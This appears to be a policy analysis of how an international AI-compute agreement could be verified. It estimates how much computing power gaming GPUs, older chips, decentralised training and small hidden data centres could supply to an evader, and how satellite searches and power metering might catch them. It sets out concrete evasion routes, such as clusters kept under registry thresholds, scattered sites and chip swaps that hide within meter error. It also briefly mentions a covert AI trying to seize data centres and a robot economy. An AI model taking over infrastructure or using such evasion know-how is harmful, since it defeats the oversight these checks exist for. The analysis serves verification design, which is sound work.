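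A full halt changes the comparison again because the declared companies stop advancing. In the exchange about failing GPUs, a member of AI Futures Project said that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one under a long halt. The critic replied that the halt would be safer, because under Plan A a secretly built AI could try to take over huge declared data centres and a robot economy, neither of which would exist if governments had dismantled the chip industry.

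The critic also put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and expected the other side to bomb any project it found. By the earlier deterrence formula, a 70% chance of discovery would deter a state that stood to lose as much as it might gain, but not one that expected to gain three times as much as it might lose.

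## Gaming GPUs, older accelerators and other untracked chips

An evader could hide AI chips from a registry that is supposed to list them, or use chips that nobody has to declare. Every registry has to define which chips it covers, and usually sets a group size above which owners must report them, because otherwise it would have to list every laptop. Even a perfect count of the chips that must be reported would not limit the number that go untracked.

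### Where the rules draw the line

US export controls apply to individual chips. Their main limit since 2023 has been a total processing performance of 4,800, or 0.3 H100e, just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100 from 2020. They also depend on performance density (speed for a given area of silicon) and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Scher and Thiergart adopt these criteria for their own proposals, but note that the US government has already had to revise them.

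Chipmakers respond to such limits by designing products that stay below them. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has an arithmetic speed of only about 0.15 H100e, but its very fast memory makes it good at running finished models. *The H20 Problem*, from the US think tank IFP, describes orders by three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million of these chips, or about 195,000 H100e, when the controls mostly exempted them. The United States has since required a licence for the H20.

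The fastest gaming GPUs exceed the 4,800 limit, but exporters can use an exception because these cards aren't meant for data centres. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* recommends keeping this distinction for now, because chip designers could get around every technical definition IAPS knows of.

MIRI's draft agreement limits groups of chips instead. Scher and colleagues treat chips as a group if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one task. Owners must move any group above 16 H100e into a declared facility. Using the chips' peak speeds, these are the largest groups that stay within the limit:

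| Chip | H100e per chip | Largest unmonitored group |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 16 |
| RTX 5090, a 2025 gaming GPU | 0.42 | 37 |
| RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming GPU | 0.33 | 47 |
| A100, a 2020 data-centre chip | 0.32 | 50 |
| V100, a 2017 data-centre chip | 0.13 | 126 |
| AI processor in a recent laptop | 0.02 | About 790 |

Scher and colleagues set the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s partly because that many would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations on training runs. But the draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s would reach in about ten weeks at the same rate. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could therefore exceed that second limit by itself.

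The threshold is also meant to spare hobbyists, who rarely own $500,000 worth of H100s. But gaming GPUs cost much less. At about $2,000 each, 48 RTX 4090s cost under $100,000, so a university lab or a small animation studio could exceed the threshold.

A lower limit forces an evader to split a project into more pieces. Hiding 30,000 H100e takes 30 groups of 1,000, 300 groups of 100 or 1,875 groups of 16. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8, which would raise the number of groups to 3,750. However, they expect clusters below 100 H100e to be quite difficult to find, so a lower limit could add many honest owners to the registry without exposing many evaders. Under the draft, governments would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips above one H100e.

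Plan A, the newer proposal from AI Futures Project, covers specialised AI chips and leaves phones and home computers alone for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that would change if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its current level, which might happen in the mid-2030s without an AI-driven boom. Governments could then cap production with tradable permits, or have makers design consumer chips that can't train AI. The redesign sounds difficult because graphics and AI use much of the same arithmetic. IAPS notes that Nvidia has limited the AI performance of some gaming GPUs, but that only slows training.

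### How much computing power goes untracked

Nvidia has put the number of PCs with its RTX graphics chips at more than 100 million. Most of them have mid-range cards, so suppose the average is 0.06 H100e. That makes 6 million H100e, more than a quarter of the 22 million H100e of AI chips implied by Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. The numbers of chips in the other rows are assumptions, meant only to show the rough scale:

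| Pool | Assumed number | H100e on paper | Usefulness for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs | 100 million | 6 million | Limited by memory and home internet |
| Laptop AI processors | 100 million | 2 million | Close to none |
| Workstation cards | 1 million | 500,000 | Fairly good |
| A100s | 1 million | 320,000 | Good |

Much of this computing power would be unavailable or hard to use. A gaming GPU usually has 8 to 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for an H100. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so even a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes nearly 140 GB, which has to be spread over several cards. Home connections are slow, and owners play games, turn their computers off or don't want to take part.

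Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten. The same article puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, which implies that a frontier run takes around 5 × 10^26 operations. Completing that run in 100 days would require about 145,000 H100s, so all the world's phones and computers together would equal roughly 1.5 to 2.9 million H100s. That is a large total, but no single actor could gather most of it.

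Astral Codex Ten argues that not even the Chinese government could secretly enlist 5% of the world's computers. That is surely right, but smaller runs need a smaller share. If the share falls in proportion to the size of the run, a run of 10^26 operations needs 1% to 2% of the world's computers, and one of 10^25 needs 0.1% to 0.2%. An evader who picked only fast gaming GPUs would need far fewer machines.

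Old data-centre chips are easier to use than gaming GPUs because they have more memory and faster links. IFP found that AI companies have kept each generation in frontier training for roughly four years, and H100s are now approaching that age. In December 2025, their generation supplied just over half as much computing power as Blackwell chips, so the equivalent of several million H100s could reach the second-hand market within a few years. If regulators raised the threshold for what counts as an AI chip to keep up with new products, H100s might drop out of the registry just as better algorithms made them more useful to an evader.

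IAPS simulated how many gaming GPUs Chinese actors could collect by 2035 and found that a well-funded effort might reach hundreds of thousands or even millions, though better enforcement could cut the number to about a third. A million RTX 4090s would equal 330,000 H100e. IAPS also cites reports that Chinese resellers are stockpiling gaming GPUs and that workshops are refitting them with more memory for AI work. It still expects such a stockpile to provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so there would be little reason to build one unless those chips were under inspection.

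### Training on gaming GPUs

Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run so far, used data-centre chips rather than consumer hardware. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia Blackwell B200s. A server with eight B200s is roughly 20 H100e, so MIRI's draft would have required every participant to declare theirs. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports plans for a much larger model on the same network.

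*Agora* (2026) presents Pluralis-8B, a better test of consumer hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer GPUs, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with help from a few machines that the organisers ran. Anyone could join, and contributors could leave without warning.

The run took 2.6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a nineteenth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B, 0.26% of a 10^25-operation run and 0.026% of a 10^26-operation run. Nineteen H100s at 40% of peak speed could have done the same work in 40 days.

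The run needed roughly 18 contributors to replace one H100. If all the run's contributors had owned an RTX 4090, their cards would have totalled 110 H100e on paper, about six times what the run delivered. The loss came partly from contributors coming and going, and partly from slow connections and weaker cards. A sixfold reduction would bring the 6 million H100e of gaming GPUs down to about one million, close to the range implied by Plan A's estimate.

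Progress has been quick from a very low base. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier project in which volunteers on consumer hardware finished a training run in 22 days that would have taken eight V100s more than three months. Eight V100s have about the peak speed of one H100, so the volunteers did the work of four or five H100s. A public run in 2025 reached 7.5 billion parameters.

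The small memory of gaming GPUs is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Pluralis splits the model between machines instead of giving each participant a full copy. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* explains that machines with little memory can then take part without limiting the model's size. *Unextractable Protocol Models* says that, with one version of this approach, communication takes up a smaller share of the work as models grow, so a larger run might waste less than Pluralis-8B did.

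Splitting the model also means no participant ever has all of its weights. An inspector who examined one machine would find only some of them, which might not show what the network was training.

### Running a finished model

Small hardware can do much more with a model that someone else has already trained. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB, which fits on 21 RTX 4090s. Allowing 25 cards in total to leave room for working memory, the model still needs only about half of the 47 that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. It would answer more slowly than in a data centre, but separate copies don't need to exchange data, so 100,000 cards could run 4,000 copies at scattered sites.

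Since chip counts can't detect this, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights inside a few closely monitored data centres, so that nobody can run it elsewhere. They warn that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. Securing weights would also do nothing about models that anyone can already download.

### Would anyone notice 100,000 gaming GPUs?

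On paper, 100,000 RTX 4090s equal about 33,000 H100e, slightly more than the 30,000 in the example run of 10^26 operations. How useful they would be depends on whether the evader builds proper clusters or links the cards over home internet connections.

IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than gaming GPUs in 2025. That is close to the difference in peak speed between an H100 and an RTX 4090, so well-built clusters of gaming GPUs might lose little speed for other reasons. If so, they would finish 10^26 operations in about three months. At the efficiency of Pluralis-8B, 100,000 contributors would need about 17 months for 10^26 operations, or 51 days for 10^25. Both figures assume that the methods still work with hundreds of times more cards than Pluralis used, which nobody has shown.

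A purchase of 100,000 gaming GPUs might well escape notice. It would cost around $200 million, against $1 billion for the same computing power in H100s, and would be a tiny share of the tens of millions of gaming GPUs sold in a normal year. Orders spread over many resellers and several months would look much like ordinary demand. A handful of US companies dominate this market, so verifiers could still ask for records of bulk sales without registering individual gamers. IAPS recommends stronger checks by those companies for the same reason.

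Power is a bigger problem for the evader. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, or perhaps 600 including its share of the rest of the computer, so 100,000 of them need about 60 MW before cooling. H100s would need 40 MW to do the same amount of computing, and Blackwell racks only 23 MW. If a search for data centres limited the evader to 20 MW, it could get about 11,000 H100e from gaming GPUs or nearly 29,000 H100e from Blackwell chips.

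Spreading the cards over 100,000 homes would hide the power use, since each card would draw 600 watts, less than a small electric heater. But many of the households would notice the noise and the bills. Scher and Thiergart cite cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for pooling so much hardware, but they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to discover a similar attempt for AI. A state could instead put 5,000 cards in each of 20 buildings. Each building would draw 3 MW, and far fewer people would need to know.

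### When this becomes the binding gap

For now, gaming GPUs add little to what an evader could get in other ways. Somebody with a hoard of 500,000 H100e has no reason to add 33,000 H100e of slower, less efficient chips. Gaming GPUs become important if a registry and inspections cut the compute available from smuggling, hoarding and secret production to well below 30,000 H100e. Further improvements to the chip count would then achieve nothing, because the evader could replace the lost compute by buying gaming GPUs in shops.

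The number of cards an evader needs is also falling. In proper clusters, about 9,000 RTX 4090s, costing $18 million and drawing 5.4 MW, could replace the 3,000 H100s in the earlier 10^25 example. If, two years from now, 830 H100s can match today's 10^26 run, so can 2,500 gaming GPUs drawing 1.5 MW. Verifiers would then have to search for buildings instead of counting chips, and the buildings would be very small.

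IAPS expects the speed advantage of data-centre GPUs to grow from threefold to fivefold by 2035, which would help declared developers stay ahead of anyone using gaming GPUs. But gaming GPUs get faster too, so this advantage would not keep a fixed level of capability out of reach. Astral Codex Ten treats this as one reason to finish the work of Plan A within a few decades. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and agreements that don't depend on trust become impossible.

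## What a search for undeclared data centres can find

If there is a large covert stock of chips, or if nobody has to register them, a verifier has to look for data centres instead of counting chips. Analysts can measure a large data centre quite well by satellite once they know where it is. There is much less evidence on how often they would find a secret one.

### What gives a data centre away

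Optical images show the equipment around a building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking AI data centres names three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

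Data centres look more ordinary the smaller they are. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 10 MW site as needing a building of only about 2,000 m² but a large array of cooling towers. That combination is unusual, because only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container with common air-conditioning units.

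Thermal images can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes over the day, and Wasil and colleagues find infrared particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. But much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell the images. SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas with 3.5-metre resolution and said it showed which parts were active. At that specified resolution, a 2,000 m² building would cover about 160 pixels, but this does not show how many unknown sites an analyst would recognise.

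Coarser heat data can mislead. Masley, a blogger, disputes a paper on land warming around data centres and calculates that server exhaust could explain at most 3% of the measured effect. Masley argues that the satellites mostly detected the warm surfaces of new buildings. This objection doesn't apply to close-up images of cooling equipment. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey that found a 50 MW unit still cold after its reported start date, though the crew already knew which roof to fly over.

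Utility records could reveal a data centre's nearly constant demand for power. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines alone. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the verifier needs the utility's cooperation and that an evader could generate power off the grid. Permits also help if owners file them honestly. In the United States, sites normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each.

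Purchase records can identify who owns chips without showing where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located data centres housing only 15% of the total. Baker and colleagues suggest also asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre components for information.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

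Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, estimate its capacity from its size and fans, and count the units. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from sources such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

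Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value should therefore usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI initially estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centre is harder still to assess because it has no obvious fans outside, and it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI thinks this design will become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

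Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database now has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

This is weak evidence about secret sites, because the owners weren't trying to hide. Epoch AI mostly learns about data centres from company announcements, news, databases and social media, and uses imagery afterwards. Its sites average 159 MW, 26 times the 6 MW site that worried Scher and Thiergart. The 54% that it doesn't cover isn't a failure rate, because the project starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites, and warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add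 up to a lot of computing power.

Imagery sometimes helps analysts find data centres. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. A tip that narrows the search to one county is valuable.

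### Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images also help check what owners say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in detail. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's project, so the two efforts aren't fully independent.

In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before the announcement supports this. But Khazna's claim in April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete doesn't fit the images. On 3 April, builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase.

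The second site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The permits available to xAI covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12, and a new permit allows 15 permanent ones.

In both cases, the analysts knew where to look. An image of Ajman from May 2024, before the announcement, shows two construction yards and some white storage units. Nothing in it would have identified the site as a future data centre. The author concludes that optical imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and that even very large ones may look too generic. Automated detection is still mostly a concept, according to the same study.

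A known address can also be hard to confirm. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used high-resolution images to check the locations of large US sites. It warns that the images may be out of date, that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus, and that some new sites may not appear.

### Searching without an address

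The closest thing to a direct test used an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They don't give a false-alarm rate, and they say their 10 MW limit depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

They may also face harder targets. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier couldn't rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. There is hardly any evidence on some kinds of concealment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater sites would be.

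Researchers have tested automated searches more thoroughly on other targets. *OGNet* (2020) describes a program that looked for oil facilities across the United States, and *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) includes a blind test on fracking wells in North Dakota.

| Search | Share of known sites found | Share of detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW | 100% | No figure |
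| Data centres below 10 MW | 0% (none of four) | No figure |
| Oil refineries | 73.5% | 76%, counting refineries and terminals together |
| Petroleum terminals | 23.9% | See above |
| Fracking wells | 90% | 15% |

OGNet found every refinery in its test images, and only a quarter of its detections there were wrong. Over the whole country, it produced 1,902 detections, and people confirmed 450 of them. A national search covers far more places without refineries than a test set does, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A data-centre classifier would probably have the same problem.

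OGNet did find 148 facilities missing from four public databases, so a broad search can turn up unlisted sites. It can also save labour. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) reports on an earlier search of about 90,000 km² of China's south-eastern coast. A program cut the area people had to examine to 135 km², and they could review its candidates in 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching by eye.

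The most encouraging precedent also comes from China. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos there in 2021, more than the "couple hundred" warheads in the country's earlier arsenal. But the silos stood in large, regular fields in open desert, and a small data centre in an industrial district has no such distinctive layout.

### How much of China have analysts covered?

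None of these tests measured how many Chinese data centres a search would find. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports 633 large and hyperscale data centres in China in 2023, while Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* describes a network of more than 250 AI data centres. When Epoch AI's database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI wasn't trying to find every Chinese site, so dividing three by 250 doesn't give a hit rate.

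Some of the usual clues are weaker in China. Substations there are often inside buildings, and the availability of permit records varies widely between countries. Still, outsiders can study a Chinese site once they know about it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling model and company disclosures to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI could not confirm a report that the campus might grow to 50 buildings.

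Horinger uses about 2.1 kW per H100e, much more than a site with Nvidia's newer chips. If a search reliably finds sites above 10 MW and misses everything smaller, these are the largest clusters that could escape it, using the earlier figures for power per chip:

| Hardware | Computing power in a 10 MW site |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 4,800 H100e |
| Nvidia H100s | 8,300 H100e |
| Nvidia Blackwell racks | 14,000 H100e |
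| Chips three years newer than Blackwell | 59,000 H100e |

The last row is already above the 30,000 H100e in the example run of 10^26 operations.

### A hundred small sites

An evader with more chips than fit in one such building can spread them over several. Suppose 500,000 H100s are spread over 100 sites of 6 MW each. If each site has an independent 2% chance of discovery, the chance that a search finds at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. At 0.5% per site, it is 39%. An evader whose possible gain and loss are equal would give up at 87% and go ahead at 39%, but no published test is precise enough to tell a 2% discovery rate per site from a 0.5% one.

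The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose the evader's disguise is equally likely to work everywhere or to leave each site with a 4% chance of discovery. The average is still 2% per site, but the chance of finding at least one site falls from 87% to 49%. Searching again may not help much, because an analyst who mistook a building for a cold store last year will probably do so again.

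If an evader's hidden sites share a design, a supplier or a maintenance crew, finding one could lead to several more. Epoch AI, for example, recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi because they resembled ones in Indiana. A careful evader would avoid such links where possible, but this would make the project slower and more expensive. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers and chain-of-custody checks on chips can still work when the clusters are small.

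Without such leads, finding one site would still leave 495,000 H100s at the other 99. With a 2% chance of finding each site, the search would find two on average, but it would have to find at least 95 to bring the remaining stock below 30,000. The search is mainly useful for proving that a violation has occurred, so its value depends on how the other parties act on that proof.

It also depends on when the proof arrives. If the 2% is a chance per year, a search has about a 4% chance of finding any of the sites in a given week. With a 30% loss from splitting the work, 500,000 H100s could finish the example run in about a week. The verifier's best opportunity is therefore before the chips start working. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates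 that OpenAI's huge site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers. Small sites in existing buildings would take less time and need far fewer people.

### From a suspicion to an inspection

Inspectors have to go inside a suspicious building to confirm that it contains AI chips, so the number of visits allowed can matter as much as the quality of the search. Suppose the same country has 10,000 innocent buildings that resemble the hidden sites, and the search wrongly flags 1% of them. The list then has about 100 innocent buildings and two hidden sites. With 20 inspections a year, in line with the 10 to 28 under the US-Russian missile treaties, inspectors could visit a fifth of the list. There is an 87% chance that at least one hidden site is on the list, but inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of entering one. Forty inspections would raise that to just over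 half.

Analysts can shorten the list by combining different kinds of evidence. A building may look ordinary but draw too much power, or have a plausible electricity bill but too many chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using seismic, acoustic or electromagnetic sensors to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites, because the sensors have to be close to the building.

The agreement has to include the right to inspect from the start. Wasil and colleagues class inspections among the methods that need the suspected state's approval, and a state with something to hide has reason to refuse a request made after a suspicious site is found. The parties also have to expect most visits to find nothing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that a cheat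 has less to fear if it can pass off anomalies as malfunctions. The warning concerns errors in computer checks, but false alarms about buildings create the same dilemma.

Inspectors also have to arrive quickly, since 5,000 H100s would fit in nine small boxes by the earlier freight calculation. Globaia points out that satellite passes in June and November give no information about August, so the verifier would need frequent images of a suspected site from when an analyst flags it until inspectors arrive. If they find an empty hall with several megawatts of cooling and power equipment, they can ask what it was for but may never be able to prove the answer.

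## Checking declared chips against observed power and heat

The owner of a declared data centre has told the verifier how many chips it holds, so the verifier can calculate how much power that many chips should need and compare it with what the site uses. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting, and see it as a way to build confidence that a site has no undeclared chips.

### How much power the chips should draw

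The basic calculation has four terms:

expected power = declared chips × rated power per chip × average load × overhead

Rated power is the most that a chip and its share of the server's other parts can draw. The chip ratings below come from MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). Hashrate Index gives 190 to 230 kW for a rack of Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Nvidia's current Blackwell chips.

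| System | Chip alone | Chip with its share of the server or rack | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.7 kW | 1.3 kW | 1.3 kW |
| Air-cooled server with 8 B200s (Blackwell) | 1.2 kW | 1.8 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Rack with 72 Blackwell chips | 1.2 kW | 1.7 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Rack with 72 Rubin chips | 2.3 kW | 2.6–3.2 kW | 0.3–0.4 kW |

The last figure depends on the type of arithmetic. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin at about 3.5 times the speed of the previous generation with 8-bit numbers but 1.6 times with 16-bit numbers. Using the 16-bit speedup, the figure would be 0.7 to 0.8 kW per H100e.

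Average load is the share of rated power that the servers use. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s, which peaked at 8.4 kW against a rating of 10.2 kW. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, added data from clusters of up to 64 servers and found that the heaviest jobs averaged at most 76% of the rating. One image-recognition job averaged 45%, because small batches of data kept the chips waiting for memory. An idle server drew 1.8 kW, or 18% of the rating.

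To account for overhead, Epoch AI adds 14% to the power of the servers for network switches and other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses are further overhead, which engineers express as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Google averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) write in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* that computing equipment can account for up to 90% of a site's load, which means a PUE as low as 1.11.

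If a site declares 100,000 H100s, all running heavy training workloads, the servers draw 97 MW and the switches bring this to about 110 MW. The whole site draws 120 to 159 MW, depending on the cooling. If the chips do lighter work, like the image-recognition job, the lower end falls to about 71 MW. So a verifier who knows the exact number of chips, but not their workload or how the building is cooled, can't predict the site's power draw to within a factor of two.

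### Too much power, or too little

| Observation | Possible violation | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| More power than expected | Undeclared chips, or newer chips than the owner declared | Hot weather, ordinary servers in the same building, engineers testing a new hall, harder work than the verifier assumed |
| Less power than expected | Declared chips have gone elsewhere or never arrived | Idle or broken chips, jobs limited by memory, late installation, generators on the site that the meter misses |

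A shortfall in power is particularly hard to interpret. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s and its servers draw 4.9 MW. The owner may have moved half the chips away and kept the rest training around the clock, or all 10,000 may be there, training about a third of the time and idling otherwise. Inspectors could find out in an afternoon by counting the chips, or by asking the owner to run every declared chip at once while they measure the power draw.

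Excesses and shortfalls can also cancel out. If 20,000 of a site's H100s sit idle, they free up about 15 MW, which could power 21,000 H100e of undeclared Blackwell chips without changing the total. An operator could also secretly replace 10,000 H100s, which draw 12 MW at the earlier planning figure of 1.2 kW each, with Blackwell racks that draw the same power but provide 17,000 H100e. The power balance would show no discrepancy, so the verifier still needs to check what kind of chips are in the racks.

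### What a 15% error can hide

Suppose the owner declares 100,000 H100s, and observers estimate that the computing equipment draws 120 MW. At 1.2 kW per chip, the two figures match exactly. But if the estimate could be off by 15%, the true draw might be 138 MW. The extra 18 MW would be enough for another 15,000 H100s. (If the 120 MW included cooling at a PUE of 1.2, there would be room for 12,500.)

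With newer chips, the same 18 MW hides more computing power:

| Undeclared chips | Computing power on 18 MW |
|---|---|
| H100s | 15,000 H100e |
| Blackwell racks | 26,000 H100e |
| Rubin racks, 8-bit arithmetic | About 54,000 H100e |

In the last two cases, a single site has room for most or all of the 30,000 H100e in the example run of 10^26 operations.

This will get worse at real sites as owners replace their chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. A 15% error would equal about 30,000 H100e today and 136,000 then, though the site's power would less than double.

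Even 15,000 H100s is too optimistic a detection threshold if 15% is the typical error, because honest sites would then often show differences that large. The verifier can reliably detect only an excess of at least about 3.3 standard deviations, by the same statistics as for plutonium at Rokkasho. With a standard deviation of 18 MW, that is 59 MW, or 49,000 H100s.

### From satellites to meters on the racks

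Where Epoch AI could check its estimates from cooling equipment against another source, they were 77% to 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so this range slightly overstates the model's accuracy. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147. At xAI's Colossus, the cooling equipment suggested 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists, against a published figure of 300 MW. All of these figures are for capacity. A half-empty hall with all its chillers installed looks the same from above as a full one, so imagery is better at revealing excess equipment than a shortage of chips.

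Utility meters measure actual use, and much more accurately. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, lists standard accuracy classes of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%. Half a percent of 120 MW is 0.6 MW, enough to run 500 H100s. The transformers that feed the meter add some further error.

A utility can only measure the power it supplies. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was delivering 150 MW to Colossus, a figure that excluded whatever xAI's gas turbines were generating on site. In an international agreement, the verifier would also have to trust a utility that the host government may own or control.

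Even with a good meter, the verifier still has to predict how much power the declared chips should draw. Newkirk and colleagues found that predictions from rated power were off by 27% to 37%, while a model fitted to measurements was off by 11.4% on average. Rated power overestimates the draw, which leaves room for undeclared chips. By that method, 100,000 H100s should draw 128 MW, but at the highest average load in the measurements they draw 97 MW, so the owner could add about 32,000 more before the servers exceeded the prediction. The fitted model is more accurate, but it covers only one type of server and a handful of jobs, and it was not tested against deliberate evasion.

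Inspectors with their own meters can avoid most of this guesswork. Baker and colleagues describe placing meters at any level from the whole site down to single chips. Finer metering takes more hardware, but it reduces the error because the verifier no longer has to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole site, and each server's power supply could have one too, but metering every chip might mean redesigning the servers.

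The chips also have built-in power sensors, which Vercellino and colleagues report are accurate to about 5%. The sensors are easy to read, but the owner controls the software that reports their readings.

With meters on both the incoming supply and every branch inside, the verifier can skip the prediction and use an energy balance:

unexplained power = incoming power − declared servers − cooling − other known equipment

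Parshall tested how closely two installed meters agree, using a pair on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology. Their readings matched to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than the meters' rated accuracy. Such close agreement mostly helps with detecting changes, such as a group of servers switching on. A meter that always reads 0.4% too high would still show the change but would misstate the total.

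For a site whose computing equipment draws 120 MW, the approximate margins compare as follows:

| Method | Error | Power in doubt | Room for H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment seen from above | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases | Up to 48 MW | 40,000 |
| Site meter and fitted model of the servers | 11.4% on average | 14 MW | 11,000 |
| Chips' own sensors | About 5% | 6 MW | 5,000 |
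| Inspectors' meters on the supply and every branch | 0.5% each, all in the evader's favour | 1.2 MW | 1,000 |

The last row assumes that all of the site's power passes through the meters. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They also suggest comparing the meter readings with the site's heat emissions, which inspectors can calculate from the flow of its cooling water and how much the water warms up. If more heat comes out than the metered electricity could produce, some of the supply is bypassing the meters.

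The balance also can't show how much computing the declared chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, but limit it more when the verifier can re-run the declared work. Their *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how the pattern of a site's power use over time can hint at the type of work.

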